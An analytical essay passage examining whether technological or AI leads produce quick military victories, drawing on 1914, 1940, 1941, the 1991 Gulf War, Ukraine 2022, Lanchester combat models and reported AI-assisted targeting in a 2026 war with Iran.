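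The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, may have been more hopeful than the generals. Ryan Easterday, an American naval officer, writes in The Strategy Bridge's *The Fallacy of the Short, Sharp War* that the chancellor expected a war of three or four months, based on Prussia's victory over France in 1870–71. Morgan-Owen replies to claims of this kind that civilians made the decision to go to war in Germany, and that many leading politicians were too gloomy to have expected a swift victory. But Bethmann Hollweg could have dreaded the war and still underestimated its length. He seems to have taken the timetable in Moltke's plan as a forecast, although Moltke himself doubted the plan.

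### France in 1940: a quick victory that nobody planned

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is the best example of one great power rapidly beating another of similar strength, but German leaders had not expected a quick victory. According to the military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser's *Blitzkrieg-Legende* (5th ed., 2022), they expected years of fighting like the First World War and made their military and economic plans to match. In the interview *Germany's new form of war*, the economic historian Adam Tooze says that in December 1939 Hitler demanded that ammunition production triple within six months but made no such demand for tanks. Those priorities would have suited a slow advance to the Channel, supported by heavy artillery fire.

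The first plan was conventional too. The historian Geoffrey Wawro explains in *Success of the German Army* that the General Staff under Franz Halder proposed another sweep through the Netherlands and Belgium, much like Schlieffen's. Hitler disliked it and eventually backed an alternative by General Erich von Manstein, in which an attack on the Low Countries would draw the best Allied troops north. Meanwhile, most of the German tanks would pass through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, cross the Meuse around Sedan and drive to the Channel, cutting those troops off.

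This plan depended on the Allies advancing into Belgium and the French reacting slowly at Sedan, and both happened. But German commanders had not agreed on how fast the tanks should advance after crossing the river. General Heinz Guderian turned west on 14 May, the day after the crossing, and drew the rest of the army after him. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 accident or design* quotes the historian Günter Roth, who says Guderian acted on his own initiative and against Halder's instructions, giving the attack a momentum that nobody had planned for. The tanks reached the Channel on 20 May.

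Mearsheimer describes the victory as a close call. He thinks the Germans would probably have failed to win quickly if the French had placed their forces somewhat differently or responded faster at Sedan. The campaign shows that a great power can collapse in six weeks, but it is much weaker evidence that an attacker can count on such a collapse, since this one surprised even the attackers.

### The Soviet Union in 1941: a quick victory planned in detail

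A year later Germany set out to win the kind of quick victory in Russia that it had won partly by accident in France. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, quotes Frieser as calling the French campaign an "improvised but successful Blitzkrieg" and the Russian one "planned but unsuccessful".

In a directive of 18 December 1940, Hitler ordered the army to destroy the bulk of the Soviet forces in western Russia in a series of bold operations. An early staff study by General Erich Marcks had estimated that the campaign would take nine to seventeen weeks. The plan depended on the belief that the Soviet Union kept most of its forces near the border and could not replace them.

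The attack surprised the Soviet army completely, and the Germans took roughly three million prisoners by the end of the year. But the Soviet Union raised new divisions faster than the planners had thought possible. In August Halder wrote in his diary that the staff had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

Fuel supply was also a problem. Weapons and Warfare describes how German tanks, which ran on petrol, had refuelled at local filling stations in the west. Russia had few filling stations, and its low-octane fuel could damage engines that were already overworked. The offensive stopped outside Moscow in early December. Hitler's offensive towards the oilfields of the Caucasus the following summer also failed.

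Germany had the better army when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and it won most of the early battles. Its planners were right about how much they could destroy but underestimated how much the Soviets could rebuild. A state with an AI lead could make the same mistake if it judged a rival by the forces it could see at the start of a war.

### Ukraine in 2022: ten days and no fallback

Russia's plan for Ukraine is unusually well documented because Ukrainian forces captured copies of the orders. Zabrodskyi, Watling and two colleagues (2022) used those orders in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body. Two of the four took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and they describe the report as testimony rather than scholarship. It is therefore not a neutral account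 of the fighting, though its description of the Russian plan draws on Russian documents.

Russia meant to invade Ukraine over ten days, occupy the country and be ready to annex it by August 2022. Missiles and aircraft would destroy Ukraine's air defences, airfields and command posts, but spare the railways and power stations that an occupier would need. Special forces and airborne troops would seize parliament, the central bank and the power stations while the security services killed or captured the country's leaders. Ground forces would surround Kyiv and cut off about half of the Ukrainian army in the east. One tank army was scheduled to be mopping up scattered units by day ten. *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), by the Oxford research centre CCW, suggests that Russia meant to secure Kyiv in two days.

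The planners made four main assumptions:

- Speed would make the foreign response irrelevant.
- Pro-Russian Ukrainians would support the occupation openly once the government was gone.
- Control of heating, electricity and money would keep the rest of the population quiet.
- The Russian army could beat the Ukrainian army in battle.

Surveys for the FSB, Russia's security service, had encouraged this thinking by portraying Ukrainians as politically apathetic and distrustful of their leaders.

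Part of Russia's plan for invading Ukraine in 2022 worked. Deception drew Ukrainian forces away from Kyiv, and Russian troops north of the capital outnumbered the defenders twelve to one. In the south, Russian troops moved fast enough to seize large areas without popular support. But Ukraine's leaders stayed in Kyiv and the country mobilised. The Russian planners had allowed for only 40,000 extra Ukrainian troops, and they sent units along roads in columns with orders to bypass resistance. Massed fire from two Ukrainian artillery brigades did much to stop the advance on Kyiv, and from April Western countries kept Ukraine supplied.

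Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no sign that anyone in Moscow had considered what would happen if a key assumption was wrong. The orders gave commanders no alternative course of action and no point at which to reconsider. Zabrodskyi and colleagues still believe that the plan could have succeeded if it had been carried out competently, and that it came closer to success than most people realise.

Russia's failure at Kyiv may not have been inevitable, but better execution might have meant losing the element of surprise. Only a tiny group knew of the plan, and many units received their orders only hours before crossing the border. This secrecy helped Russia gain its advantage outside Kyiv but left its troops unprepared to use it.

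### Why leaders hope for short wars

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two governments disagree about their relative strength, so that both expect to gain by fighting, and that battles then show them who was right. James Fearon objected that this doesn't explain why the disagreement lasts until war begins, since a sensible government that sees its rival preparing to fight should consider what the rival might know. His answer was that states can't simply share what they know, because they have reasons to hide their strengths and to bluff. He added that wars can begin without any mistake about strength, for instance when a declining state does not trust a rising one to keep its promises.

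Stephen Van Evera blamed military doctrine, arguing that a "cult of the offensive" before 1914 led governments to believe that attackers had a large advantage. This made it seem easy to strike first and dangerous to wait. Morgan-Owen accepts that officers admired the offensive but denies that they therefore expected a short war. The French general Ferdinand Foch, a leading advocate of attack, wrote that modern wars would absorb all of a nation's resources. France and Russia planned early offensives partly because each needed the other to keep German troops busy.

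Another explanation is psychological. Dominic Johnson argued in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that people evolved to overrate themselves because confidence helps them persist and bluff. He and his colleagues later had volunteers lead imaginary countries in a war game, and those who expected to do best were more likely to attack without provocation. But the volunteers risked nothing, so the game is weak evidence of how a cabinet behaves.

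In a 2007 article, "Why Hawks Win", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon applied similar ideas to foreign policy, arguing that ordinary biases, including optimism and an illusion of control, favour advisers who recommend force. American Heritage's *Optimism in War* disputes their history with examples of commanders who were too pessimistic. British and French generals underrated their chances against Hitler between 1936 and 1939. General George McClellan repeatedly overestimated the Confederate army in the American Civil War, and Ludwig von Benedek, who commanded the Austrians in 1866, probably expected defeat before the fighting began. Kahneman and Renshon also wrote that almost every decision-maker in the First World War predicted a fairly quick and easy victory, but the later research on 1914 makes that claim hard to accept.

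These examples show that leaders make mistakes in both directions, but pessimists rarely start wars. Suppose a hundred governments are each considering an attack with a 40 per cent chance of quick success. Their estimates of that chance range evenly from 20 to 60 per cent, so on average they are right. If only those with estimates above 50 per cent attack, there will be about 25 attacks. The attackers' average estimate will be about 55 per cent, but only about 40 per cent of them will succeed quickly. Leaders who start wars would therefore look overconfident even though governments in general were not. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the cases observed are not typical of all the cases that matter.

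Not every failed attack results from optimism. Mearsheimer (2018), in *Conventional Deterrence*, an interview about his earlier book of that name, cites Japan in 1941 and Egypt in 1973, which both attacked for political reasons although they thought military success very unlikely. Easterday recounts that Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, doubted that America would accept an early defeat as final.

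Easterday's explanation fits these cases better than optimism alone. A government that cannot win a long war asks its officers for a way to win a short one. Their plan works only if the enemy accepts an early defeat, and in a crisis the politicians forget that condition. The officers plan for a short war because a long one would be hopeless, so the plan's timetable is poor evidence of how long the war will last.

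### Does attrition decide wars between great powers?

The historian Cathal Nolan thinks the hope of quick victory is nearly always an illusion when major powers fight each other. In History News Network's *The Short War Illusion*, a summary of the case in his book *The Allure of Battle* (2017), he argues that most such wars since at least the seventeenth century have been contests of endurance, usually won by the side that could absorb early defeats, mobilise its people and industry, and keep replacing its losses. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae and Napoleon crushed his enemies at Austerlitz, but both eventually lost their wars.

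Nolan allows some exceptions, including Prussia's victories over Austria at Königgrätz in 1866 and over France at Sedan in 1870, though the war with France continued until 1871. Nolan dismisses Germany's defeat of Poland in 1939 as a success against a minor power and says Germany was "more lucky than good" in France in 1940.

Reviewers of Cathal J. Nolan's *The Allure of Battle* have mostly accepted its main argument but objected to its scope. Peaty (2020), in *Review of The Allure of Battle*, agrees that truly decisive battles are rare but notes that many historians still count Waterloo and Midway among them. Frank Hoffman, in Modern War Institute's *Cathal J. Nolan, The Allure of Battle*, finds the book too focused on Europe and land warfare, although he thinks the American submarine campaign against Japan would have supported its argument.

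A more serious problem is that Nolan gives most weight to the largest wars. A war that ends in six weeks seldom becomes one of them, because it has little time to draw in other countries or kill millions of people. If Austria had fought on after Königgrätz and France had joined in, the war of 1866 might now be on Nolan's list of long struggles. Attrition will therefore look more common among the largest wars than among all the wars that might have become large.

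Nolan's argument also counts against some claims about AI more than others. If endurance and production decide great-power wars, a lead of a few months that brings cyberattacks but few new factories should worry a large rival less. A lead that multiplied industrial output, as Aschenbrenner expects from robot factories, would be a major advantage in the kind of war Nolan describes, though victory might still be slow.

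### Applying the record to AI

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that wars often start when an aggressor believes it has found a way to win quickly and easily, often thanks to technology it adopted before its adversary. AI may be especially tempting because it can speed up fighting and attacks on command systems. A government might believe it could remove an enemy's leaders before they had time to respond.

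The commentary lists failures that include Germany in 1914 and 1941, the theorists who thought bombing would quickly break a population's will, both North Korea and the United States in Korea, the United States in Vietnam, and Russia in 2022. It concludes that "some partial advantage in AI" will not make rapid victory predictable. The Economist's *Optimism has made wars likelier and bloodier*, a review of Lawrence Freedman's history of predictions about war, reports a similar warning from Freedman that policymakers should distrust anyone who promises an easy victory and underestimates how resourceful the enemy will be.

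The commentary's argument is persuasive as a warning about the temptation to attack. Governments will misjudge their AI leads in both directions, and one that greatly overestimates its lead is more likely to attack than one that underestimates it. The argument is weaker as a forecast. The commentary acknowledges that rapid victories sometimes happen but does not count them, and a list of famous failures cannot give a base rate. Technology also played little part in some of the failures, such as North Korea's. Finally, the conclusion is about a partial advantage, while those who expect AI to be decisive are talking about an overwhelming one.

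Mearsheimer was more categorical in his 2018 interview, saying he did not expect AI to make conventional deterrence any more or less likely to work. He did not explain why, and he was speaking before today's AI systems existed. He was less sure about cyberattacks that might paralyse an enemy's army at the start of a war. He did not know whether they would favour whoever struck first or whether the victim would still be able to wreck the attacker's command systems in return.

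### What a proper count would need

Claims about how often plans for a short war succeed are common, but they come without counts. Easterday calls quick, decisive victories the exception. Nolan told Boston University's *The Allure of Battle* that "almost everyone has been wrong that the war will be short". Peaty writes that, of the major wars since German unification, only the Six-Day War and the 1991 Gulf War were as short as their planners expected. That list omits India's thirteen-day victory in 1971, though Peaty may not count it as a major war.

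Mearsheimer at least defines the terms of his list in *Bound to Lose*. A blitzkrieg is an armoured attack that breaks through the enemy's front and drives deep into the rear, wrecking the defending army's communications and supplies. A "fair fight" is one between armies whose troops and weapons are roughly equal in quantity and quality.

| Type of fight | Attacker won | Attacker failed |
|---|---|---|
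| Fair | France 1940 | Soviet Union 1941, Soviet Union 1942, Ardennes 1944 |
| Unfair | Manchuria 1945, South Korea 1950, Egypt 1956, Egypt 1967, East Pakistan 1971, Cambodia 1979, Kuwait 1991 | None |

Several of these entries are debatable. Mearsheimer counts offensives, so North Korea's invasion is a success because it shattered the South Korean army, although North Korea did not win the war. The list also omits Iraq's attack on Iran, Russia's attack on Ukraine, and Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which the essay describes as a failed blitzkrieg in a fair fight. Counting Korea and these three as failures would reduce the success rate from eight in eleven to seven in fourteen. If all three additions were fair fights, attackers would have won only one of seven fair fights.

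The sample is even smaller than it looks, because the same German army fought all four of the original fair fights within five years. Mearsheimer also leaves out short-war plans that did not use tanks in this way, including those of 1866 and 1914. His book *Conventional Deterrence* does not fill the gap, because in it he studied selected crises, mainly in Europe and the Middle East, to explain why states did or did not attack.

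In the older Correlates of War list, about eleven of the 79 wars were quick and decisive victories for the initiator. We don't know how many initiators planned on a short war, so we can only roughly estimate how often such plans worked. If every initiator planned on one, the success rate was 14 per cent. If only half did, and all eleven victories came from such plans, the rate was 28 per cent. If only a third did, on the same assumption, it was 42 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

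A better count would draw on plans in government archives as well as the results of fighting. It would include small seizures that succeeded with too little bloodshed to count as wars, such as Russia's capture of Crimea in 2014, and these would raise the success rate. Researchers would also have to decide how to treat plans that governments abandoned. Mearsheimer notes that German generals talked Hitler out of attacking France soon after the fall of Poland in 1939. If officers often stop the worst plans, then the plans that governments carry out often fail despite being better than average.

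The distinction between fair and unfair fights is the most important part of Mearsheimer's count for assessing an AI lead. If a lead of a few years made two great powers as unequal as the coalition and Iraq were in 1991, Germany's failure in 1941 would be a poor guide to the outcome. But Mearsheimer sorted his cases after the fighting had shown how good each army was, and an attacker has to judge beforehand. Many observers, inside and outside Russia and Ukraine, expected far more of the Russian army in February 2022 than it delivered. Mearsheimer now calls that war a fair fight from the start, but it did not look like one to the Russian planners, who aimed to win in ten days.

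## Does better technology bring quick victory?

Better weapons have often won battles quickly, and a few times they have helped bring down a government within weeks. They have less often produced lasting political results, and their effect in battle has depended on how well the other side fought. Aschenbrenner's main precedent is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks and lost very few soldiers. Military analysts still dispute how much of that success was due to technology.

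### Checking the figures from 1991

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's victory in the Gulf War to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He writes that the coalition crushed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 troops and 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. These figures are close to the usual ones, but some don't measure what they seem to.

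Aschenbrenner is right that very few coalition soldiers died, but he mislabels the 292 deaths, which were all American and only half of which happened in battle. GulfLINK, a Pentagon website about the war, lists 147 American battle deaths and 145 others. As the fighting ended, the allies had reported 138 killed in action, including 59 from countries other than the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Numbers*. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) puts the coalition's losses at 240 out of 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000.

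Estimates of Iraqi tank losses vary. An early tally on GulfLINK (1996) gives 4,000 out of 4,230, US Central Command estimated 3,700 in March 1991, and a Wikipedia article copied on EncycloReader gives 3,300. The same article lists the coalition's 31 tanks as "destroyed/disabled", so not all of them were total losses. Biddle reports that bombing destroyed about 48 per cent of Iraq's tanks before the ground attack began and that about 2,000 survived. This implies that more than 1,800 were lost before the ground war, so the ratio of 100 to one does not describe the results of combat between tanks.

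The 100-hour ground campaign followed nearly six weeks of bombing. Before that, the coalition spent more than five months assembling its forces in Saudi Arabia while Iraq did nothing to stop it. The airlift eventually carried more than 500,000 passengers and almost 600,000 tons of cargo, according to GulfLINK. A great power that expected an attack would probably try to disrupt a build-up on that scale.

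Aschenbrenner also says the coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers. That is fair for tanks, since the early tally gives the allies 3,360, but not for troops. The Project on Defense Alternatives' *The Wages of War* puts the number of Iraqi troops actually in the theatre at 360,000, less than half the coalition's total.

He gives no source for the lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq's best tank, the T-72, entered Soviet service in the early 1970s, and the American M1A1 followed in the mid-1980s, a gap of about twelve years. Many Iraqi tanks were much older, but some coalition tanks were too.

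### Why did the coalition lose so few soldiers?

Most analysts expected the coalition to win the 1991 Gulf War, but every published forecast overestimated its casualties, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten. Even Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War was over ten times as high as the coalition's. Biddle argues that neither better weapons nor Iraqi incompetence can explain such low losses alone. US Marines attacked in 1960s tanks that lacked the armour and sights of the Army's M1A1s, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s almost always lost to a skilled training force that simulated T-72s. Other armies had also fought as badly as Iraq's without losing so one-sidedly.

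Biddle's explanation is that new technology made old mistakes far more damaging. His main example is a battle on 26 February near a map line called 73 Easting, where an American cavalry regiment ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, in a sandstorm. Nine American tanks and twelve lighter Bradley vehicles hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, Iraq had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley.

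The Iraqi crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The mounds gave away their positions and could not stop a modern shell. American thermal sights, which detect heat, could pick out the exposed tanks through the dust, from distances at which the Iraqis saw nothing. The Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, many crews mistook the first explosions for another air raid and ran to shelters, leaving their tanks empty.

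The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body, had built a detailed computer simulation of this battle. Biddle used it to vary the technology and the mistakes separately.

| American technology and skill | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Exposed positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning | 5 |
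| As in the real battle | Exposed positions | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Exposed positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Exposed positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Exposed positions and no warning | 40 |
| Same technology, but a straggling attack | Exposed positions and no warning | More than 25 |

In the simulation, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles, despite their better weapons, when the Iraqi defence made no mistakes. But correcting only one of the two mistakes hardly helped the Iraqis as long as the Americans kept their full technology. The standard for a faultless defence was also very high. Biddle (1997) explains in his reply to critics, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, that the simulated Iraqi crews fought as well as American ones except where he had introduced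 a mistake.

These results can support either side of the argument about AI. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little between equally skilled ones. A rival six months behind in AI would have capable AI of its own, which might help it avoid the crude errors that proved disastrous for the Iraqis. But the simulations suggest that defenders must make fewer mistakes as the attacker's technology improves. With a large enough lead, even a defence without mistakes might fail. Biddle's simulations could not test that, because they included no weapons more advanced than those of 1991.

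The political scientist Daryl Press replied that either the coalition's technology or its skill alone was enough to win. He pointed to the fighting at Burqan, where lightly equipped Marines beat an Iraqi counterattack without loss, and at Wadi al-Batin, where American tanks won at close range, without the advantage of their longer reach. Biddle answered that defenders often repel attacks with few losses, so Burqan is weak evidence about assaults on prepared positions. He calculated that at Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored no more than 11 hits at point-blank range, but still knocked out four M1A1s.

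Biddle's argument about those battles is stronger. But he was explaining the coalition's record-low losses, while Press was asking why the war was so lopsided. Biddle accepts that the coalition's victory surprised nobody. A state trying to dominate its rivals could accept far heavier losses than the coalition suffered, so Press's question may be more useful for AI.

The role of air power is also disputed. Thomas Keaney, another critic of Biddle, gave most weight to the coalition's air technology. Press argued in another article that the bombing had not seriously weakened Iraq's ability to fight, although *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a blog post about that article, calls his evidence inconclusive. The bombing destroyed less than a quarter of the Republican Guard's tanks. It may have done as much damage indirectly, because crews learned that their tanks were the most dangerous place to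 be.

### A quick victory that left Saddam Hussein in power

The Gulf War was quick, lasting 43 days from the first air strikes to the ceasefire. It was also decisive if the aim was to free Kuwait, which was still independent five years later. Lacquement (2020) observes in *The Gulf War 30 Years Later* that many people regard the war as an unequivocal success for the United States. But its scope was narrow. The coalition beat Iraq, a medium-sized country that had no nuclear weapons, and did not try to occupy it. Saddam Hussein crushed the uprisings that followed, and the United States spent the next twelve years containing him with sanctions and air patrols.

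Because Saddam stayed in power, the Gulf War is a precedent only for enforcing a limited demand. The coalition could probably have gone further, so his survival doesn't prove that its technology had reached a limit. But to get anything like the submission that Bostrom's definition requires, the United States would have had to take Baghdad and control what came next, as it tried to do in 2003.

### Do better-equipped armies usually win?

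In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle tested his argument on a wider range of wars, using case studies and statistics. He measured technology partly by how recently each side's main weapons had entered service. Standard measures of numbers and wealth predicted the winner little better than a coin toss, and a lead in technology did not help much either. According to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, Biddle puts more weight on "force employment", or how armies use their troops and weapons. In his view, the armies that did well after 1918 were mostly those that learned to disperse, use cover, and coordinate infantry, armour and artillery.

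This is useful evidence against treating new weapons as a guarantee of victory, but it has two limits. Governments that know they are hopelessly outclassed usually give in without fighting, so wars tend to happen when the weaker side sees some chance. Most opponents in these wars also had weapons of roughly similar age. We can therefore learn about ordinary leads of a few years from these statistics, but very little about the gap of several decades that Aschenbrenner expects from AI.

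### Afghanistan, Iraq and Vietnam

The United States attacked Afghanistan on 7 October 2001 with aircraft, small teams of special forces and Afghan allies, who did most of the fighting on the ground. Kabul fell in five weeks and Kandahar, the Taliban's last stronghold, in two months. American troops invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and controlled central Baghdad three weeks later. Both invasions are among the few quick and lasting overthrows of a government on record in wars between states.

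But the Americans also wanted to leave behind stable, friendly governments, and that took far longer. About 140 American soldiers died in the first six weeks in Iraq, and more than 4,300 in the eight years of occupation that followed. In Afghanistan, the Taliban regrouped and fought on for two decades, often with rifles and home-made bombs, until they retook Kabul in August 2021. Precision weapons are most useful against targets that an army can identify, but the insurgents lived among civilians. Defeating them required reliable police, local informants and a government that people would defend.

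In Vietnam, better technology did not bring even a quick military victory. The United States had helicopters, heavy bombers and control of most of the sky, and it dropped more than twice as many tons of bombs on Indochina as it had in the whole of the Second World War. But outside help narrowed the technological gap, as the Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam with anti-aircraft missiles and China sent weapons and labour. Fear of a war with China also kept American ground troops out of the North. American forces left in 1973, and the North captured Saigon in 1975.

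AI might make occupation easier. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator could police a country with millions of obedient robots, while AI watched every citizen for signs of dissent. An occupier could use the same tools instead of relying on local police, who might be corrupt, frightened or secretly on the other side. No occupier had anything similar in these three wars. The occupier would still need to build the robots, move them into a hostile country and protect them there, so this route to lasting control depends on production as well as software.

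### How numbers can cancel quality

A rival with worse weapons can also try to build more of them. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of how numbers trade off against quality. The mathematician Niall MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains how it works. Suppose R red units fight G green ones. Each red unit destroys r green units an hour, and each green unit destroys g red ones. The two sides then shrink at these rates:

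dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides shows that rR² − gG² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, green runs out of units first and red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because an extra unit adds its own fire and also draws some of the enemy's fire away from the rest of its side.

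In MacKay's example, each green unit is three times as effective as a red one, but there are twice as many reds. The reds win because the model multiplies effectiveness by the square of numbers, and two squared is more than three. Under this rule, a side with three times as many units can match an enemy whose units are nine times as effective.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applies this law to AI. In its example, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 300 autonomous jets fight 950 cheap drones, and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win, with about 300 left. The jets shoot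 down about 650 drones, little more than two for each jet lost. If the two sides had equal numbers, the jets would start by shooting down nine drones for each jet lost.

### The German jets of 1945

The report's historical example is the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service. It rates the jet as about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller-driven fighter. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage, and the Americans had many more. If 1,500 Mustangs had met 100 of the jets in a single battle, the American side would have been 25 times as strong, and each jet would have needed to be 225 times as effective as a Mustang to make the fight even.

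The fighting was spread over many smaller encounters. The AAHS, an American aviation history society, tabulated US records that credit American pilots with shooting down 140 Me 262 jets on 42 occasions between August 1944 and April 1945. The pilots caught many of the jets taking off or landing, when the planes could not use their speed. The Germans also lacked fuel, and the new engines were unreliable. By April 1944, before the jets entered combat, Germany's conventional fighters were already outnumbered six or eight to one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Coming of the German Jets*. The Me 262 is therefore a good example of a technological leap that came too late and in too small a quantity, but weaker evidence of what a few thousand well-supplied jets would have done a year earlier.

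### Where the square law fails

The square law assumes that every unit can fire at the enemy from the start and that both sides fight until one is gone. Under other conditions, numbers matter less. If both sides fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does, extra units on one side also give the enemy more to hit. Strength then rises in proportion to numbers (the "linear law"), and a side needs nine times as many units to offset a ninefold edge in quality. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the linear law to indirect fire and to ancient combat with hand weapons, and the square law to direct fire.

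MacKay adds that when a few excellent units face a huge number of poor ones, the excellent units are never short of targets, while most of the enemy can't get into the fight. The early stages then follow something closer to the linear law, even though both sides are aiming. A small force with a large technological lead may therefore do much better than the square law predicts.

Data from real battles do not settle which law to use. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that the square law accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in data from Iwo Jima (1945), but the linear law still accounts for 90 per cent. Neither law works well for Kursk, the tank battle of 1943. An analysis of many battles, cited by MacKay, implies that strength rises with numbers to the power of only about 0.7. The three rules give very different results for the imagined battle between 1,500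 Mustangs and 100 jets.

| How strength rises with numbers | Numbers needed to cancel a ninefold edge | Strength of 1,500 Mustangs relative to 100 jets |
|---|---|---|
| With the square | 3 times | 25 times |
| In proportion | 9 times | 1.7 times |
| To the power of 0.7 | 23 times | 0.74 times |

Under the last rule, the jets would have been about a third stronger than the Americans. MacKay warns that the fitted values vary so much between battles that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle. The claim that three times the numbers cancels a ninefold edge is best treated as true under one set of conditions.

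A better-equipped side can also try to avoid those conditions. If the 300 jets in the RAND example could fight the 950 drones half at a time, they would destroy them all and have about 200 left. Speed, range and better information make it easier to fight an enemy one part at a time, and AI might improve all three.

Burdette and his colleagues suggest that a ninefold advantage is probably about the most that one side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. The gap can be much larger against an unsophisticated one, as the battle of 73 Easting shows. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire while destroying 113. Under the square law, this implies that each American vehicle was about 95 times as effective as an Iraqi one, and that the Iraqis would have needed about 660 vehicles to make the fight even. The estimate of effectiveness reflects surprise and bad positions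 as well as weapons, and it is very rough because it rests on a single American loss. Anyone who expects a similar gap between two AI powers has to assume that the weaker one would fight more like Iraq than like a sophisticated opponent.

The RAND report expects AI to favour quantity, because robotic aircraft need no pilots, life support or regular training flights. It estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. For the same money, a country could field 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, which under the square law would offset a 22-fold advantage in quality. The report also expects AI to help armies hide, by running swarms of decoys and faking radio traffic. One of its reasons is that no known method can quickly combine data from many sensors in every case, but this is weak because a method that fails on the hardest cases can still find most of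 the tanks. A stronger reason it gives is that even superintelligence can't analyse information that its sensors never collected.

Cheap drones would help a country that is behind in AI only if it could build more of them than the leader. But Aschenbrenner expects the leader's robot factories to outproduce everyone else. Under the square law, doubling the number of weapons is worth as much as making each one four times better, so those factories could matter more than improvements in the weapons.

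## Has AI made wars shorter so far?

AI has greatly sped up the choice of targets, but there is little sign that it has shortened wars. The main test is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces, using AI to help pick targets, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day, and Israeli missiles killed Iran's supreme leader. Yet in early December Iran's government was still in power, American warships were blockading its ports and no settlement was in sight. The twelve-day war of June 2025 and the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026 were far quicker, but nobody has shown that AI was the reason.

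### The forecast of four to five weeks

On 1 March, the war's second day, President Trump said it had always been "about a four-week process" (Good Morning America, 2026). The next day he projected four to five weeks but said the United States could go on for far longer (MPR News, *Trump says Iran operations likely to last 4 to 5 weeks*, 2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declined to set a timetable and said that "four weeks, two weeks, six weeks" were all possible (Kurdistan24, *US War Secretary Says Iran War Could Last Up to Six Weeks*, 2026). In the third week, *Pentagon sees Iran war lasting up to six weeks, Trump aide says* (Judson, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's own estimate was four to six weeks.

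These forecasts were accurate about the bombing. Trump ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, after 38 days, or about five and a half weeks. But the forecasts covered only the operation, and Iran went on resisting after it stopped. Captured Russian orders for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine at least set out what was supposed to follow the fighting, however unrealistically. American plans for Iran are still secret, so we don't know whether they did the same.

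### What AI did in the bombing

The US military chose many of its targets with the Maven Smart System, a program built by the company Palantir. CSIS, an American research organisation, describes how it works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals appear on one map. Computer-vision models draw a labelled box around anything that looks like a target, and analysts check the label. The user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, and the user orders the strike and watches the result.

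Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and supplied their coordinates.

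Officials have confirmed the general picture. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in a briefing on 11 March that AI helped his staff sift data in seconds and decide "faster than the enemy can react". In a report on Jewish World Review, a spokesman for his command called the programs "tools, to assist" people and said they did the first screening so that analysts could concentrate on checking. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, according to Defense One (2026).

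The clearest measure of the benefit comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven greatly reduced the labour needed, but the output was the same.

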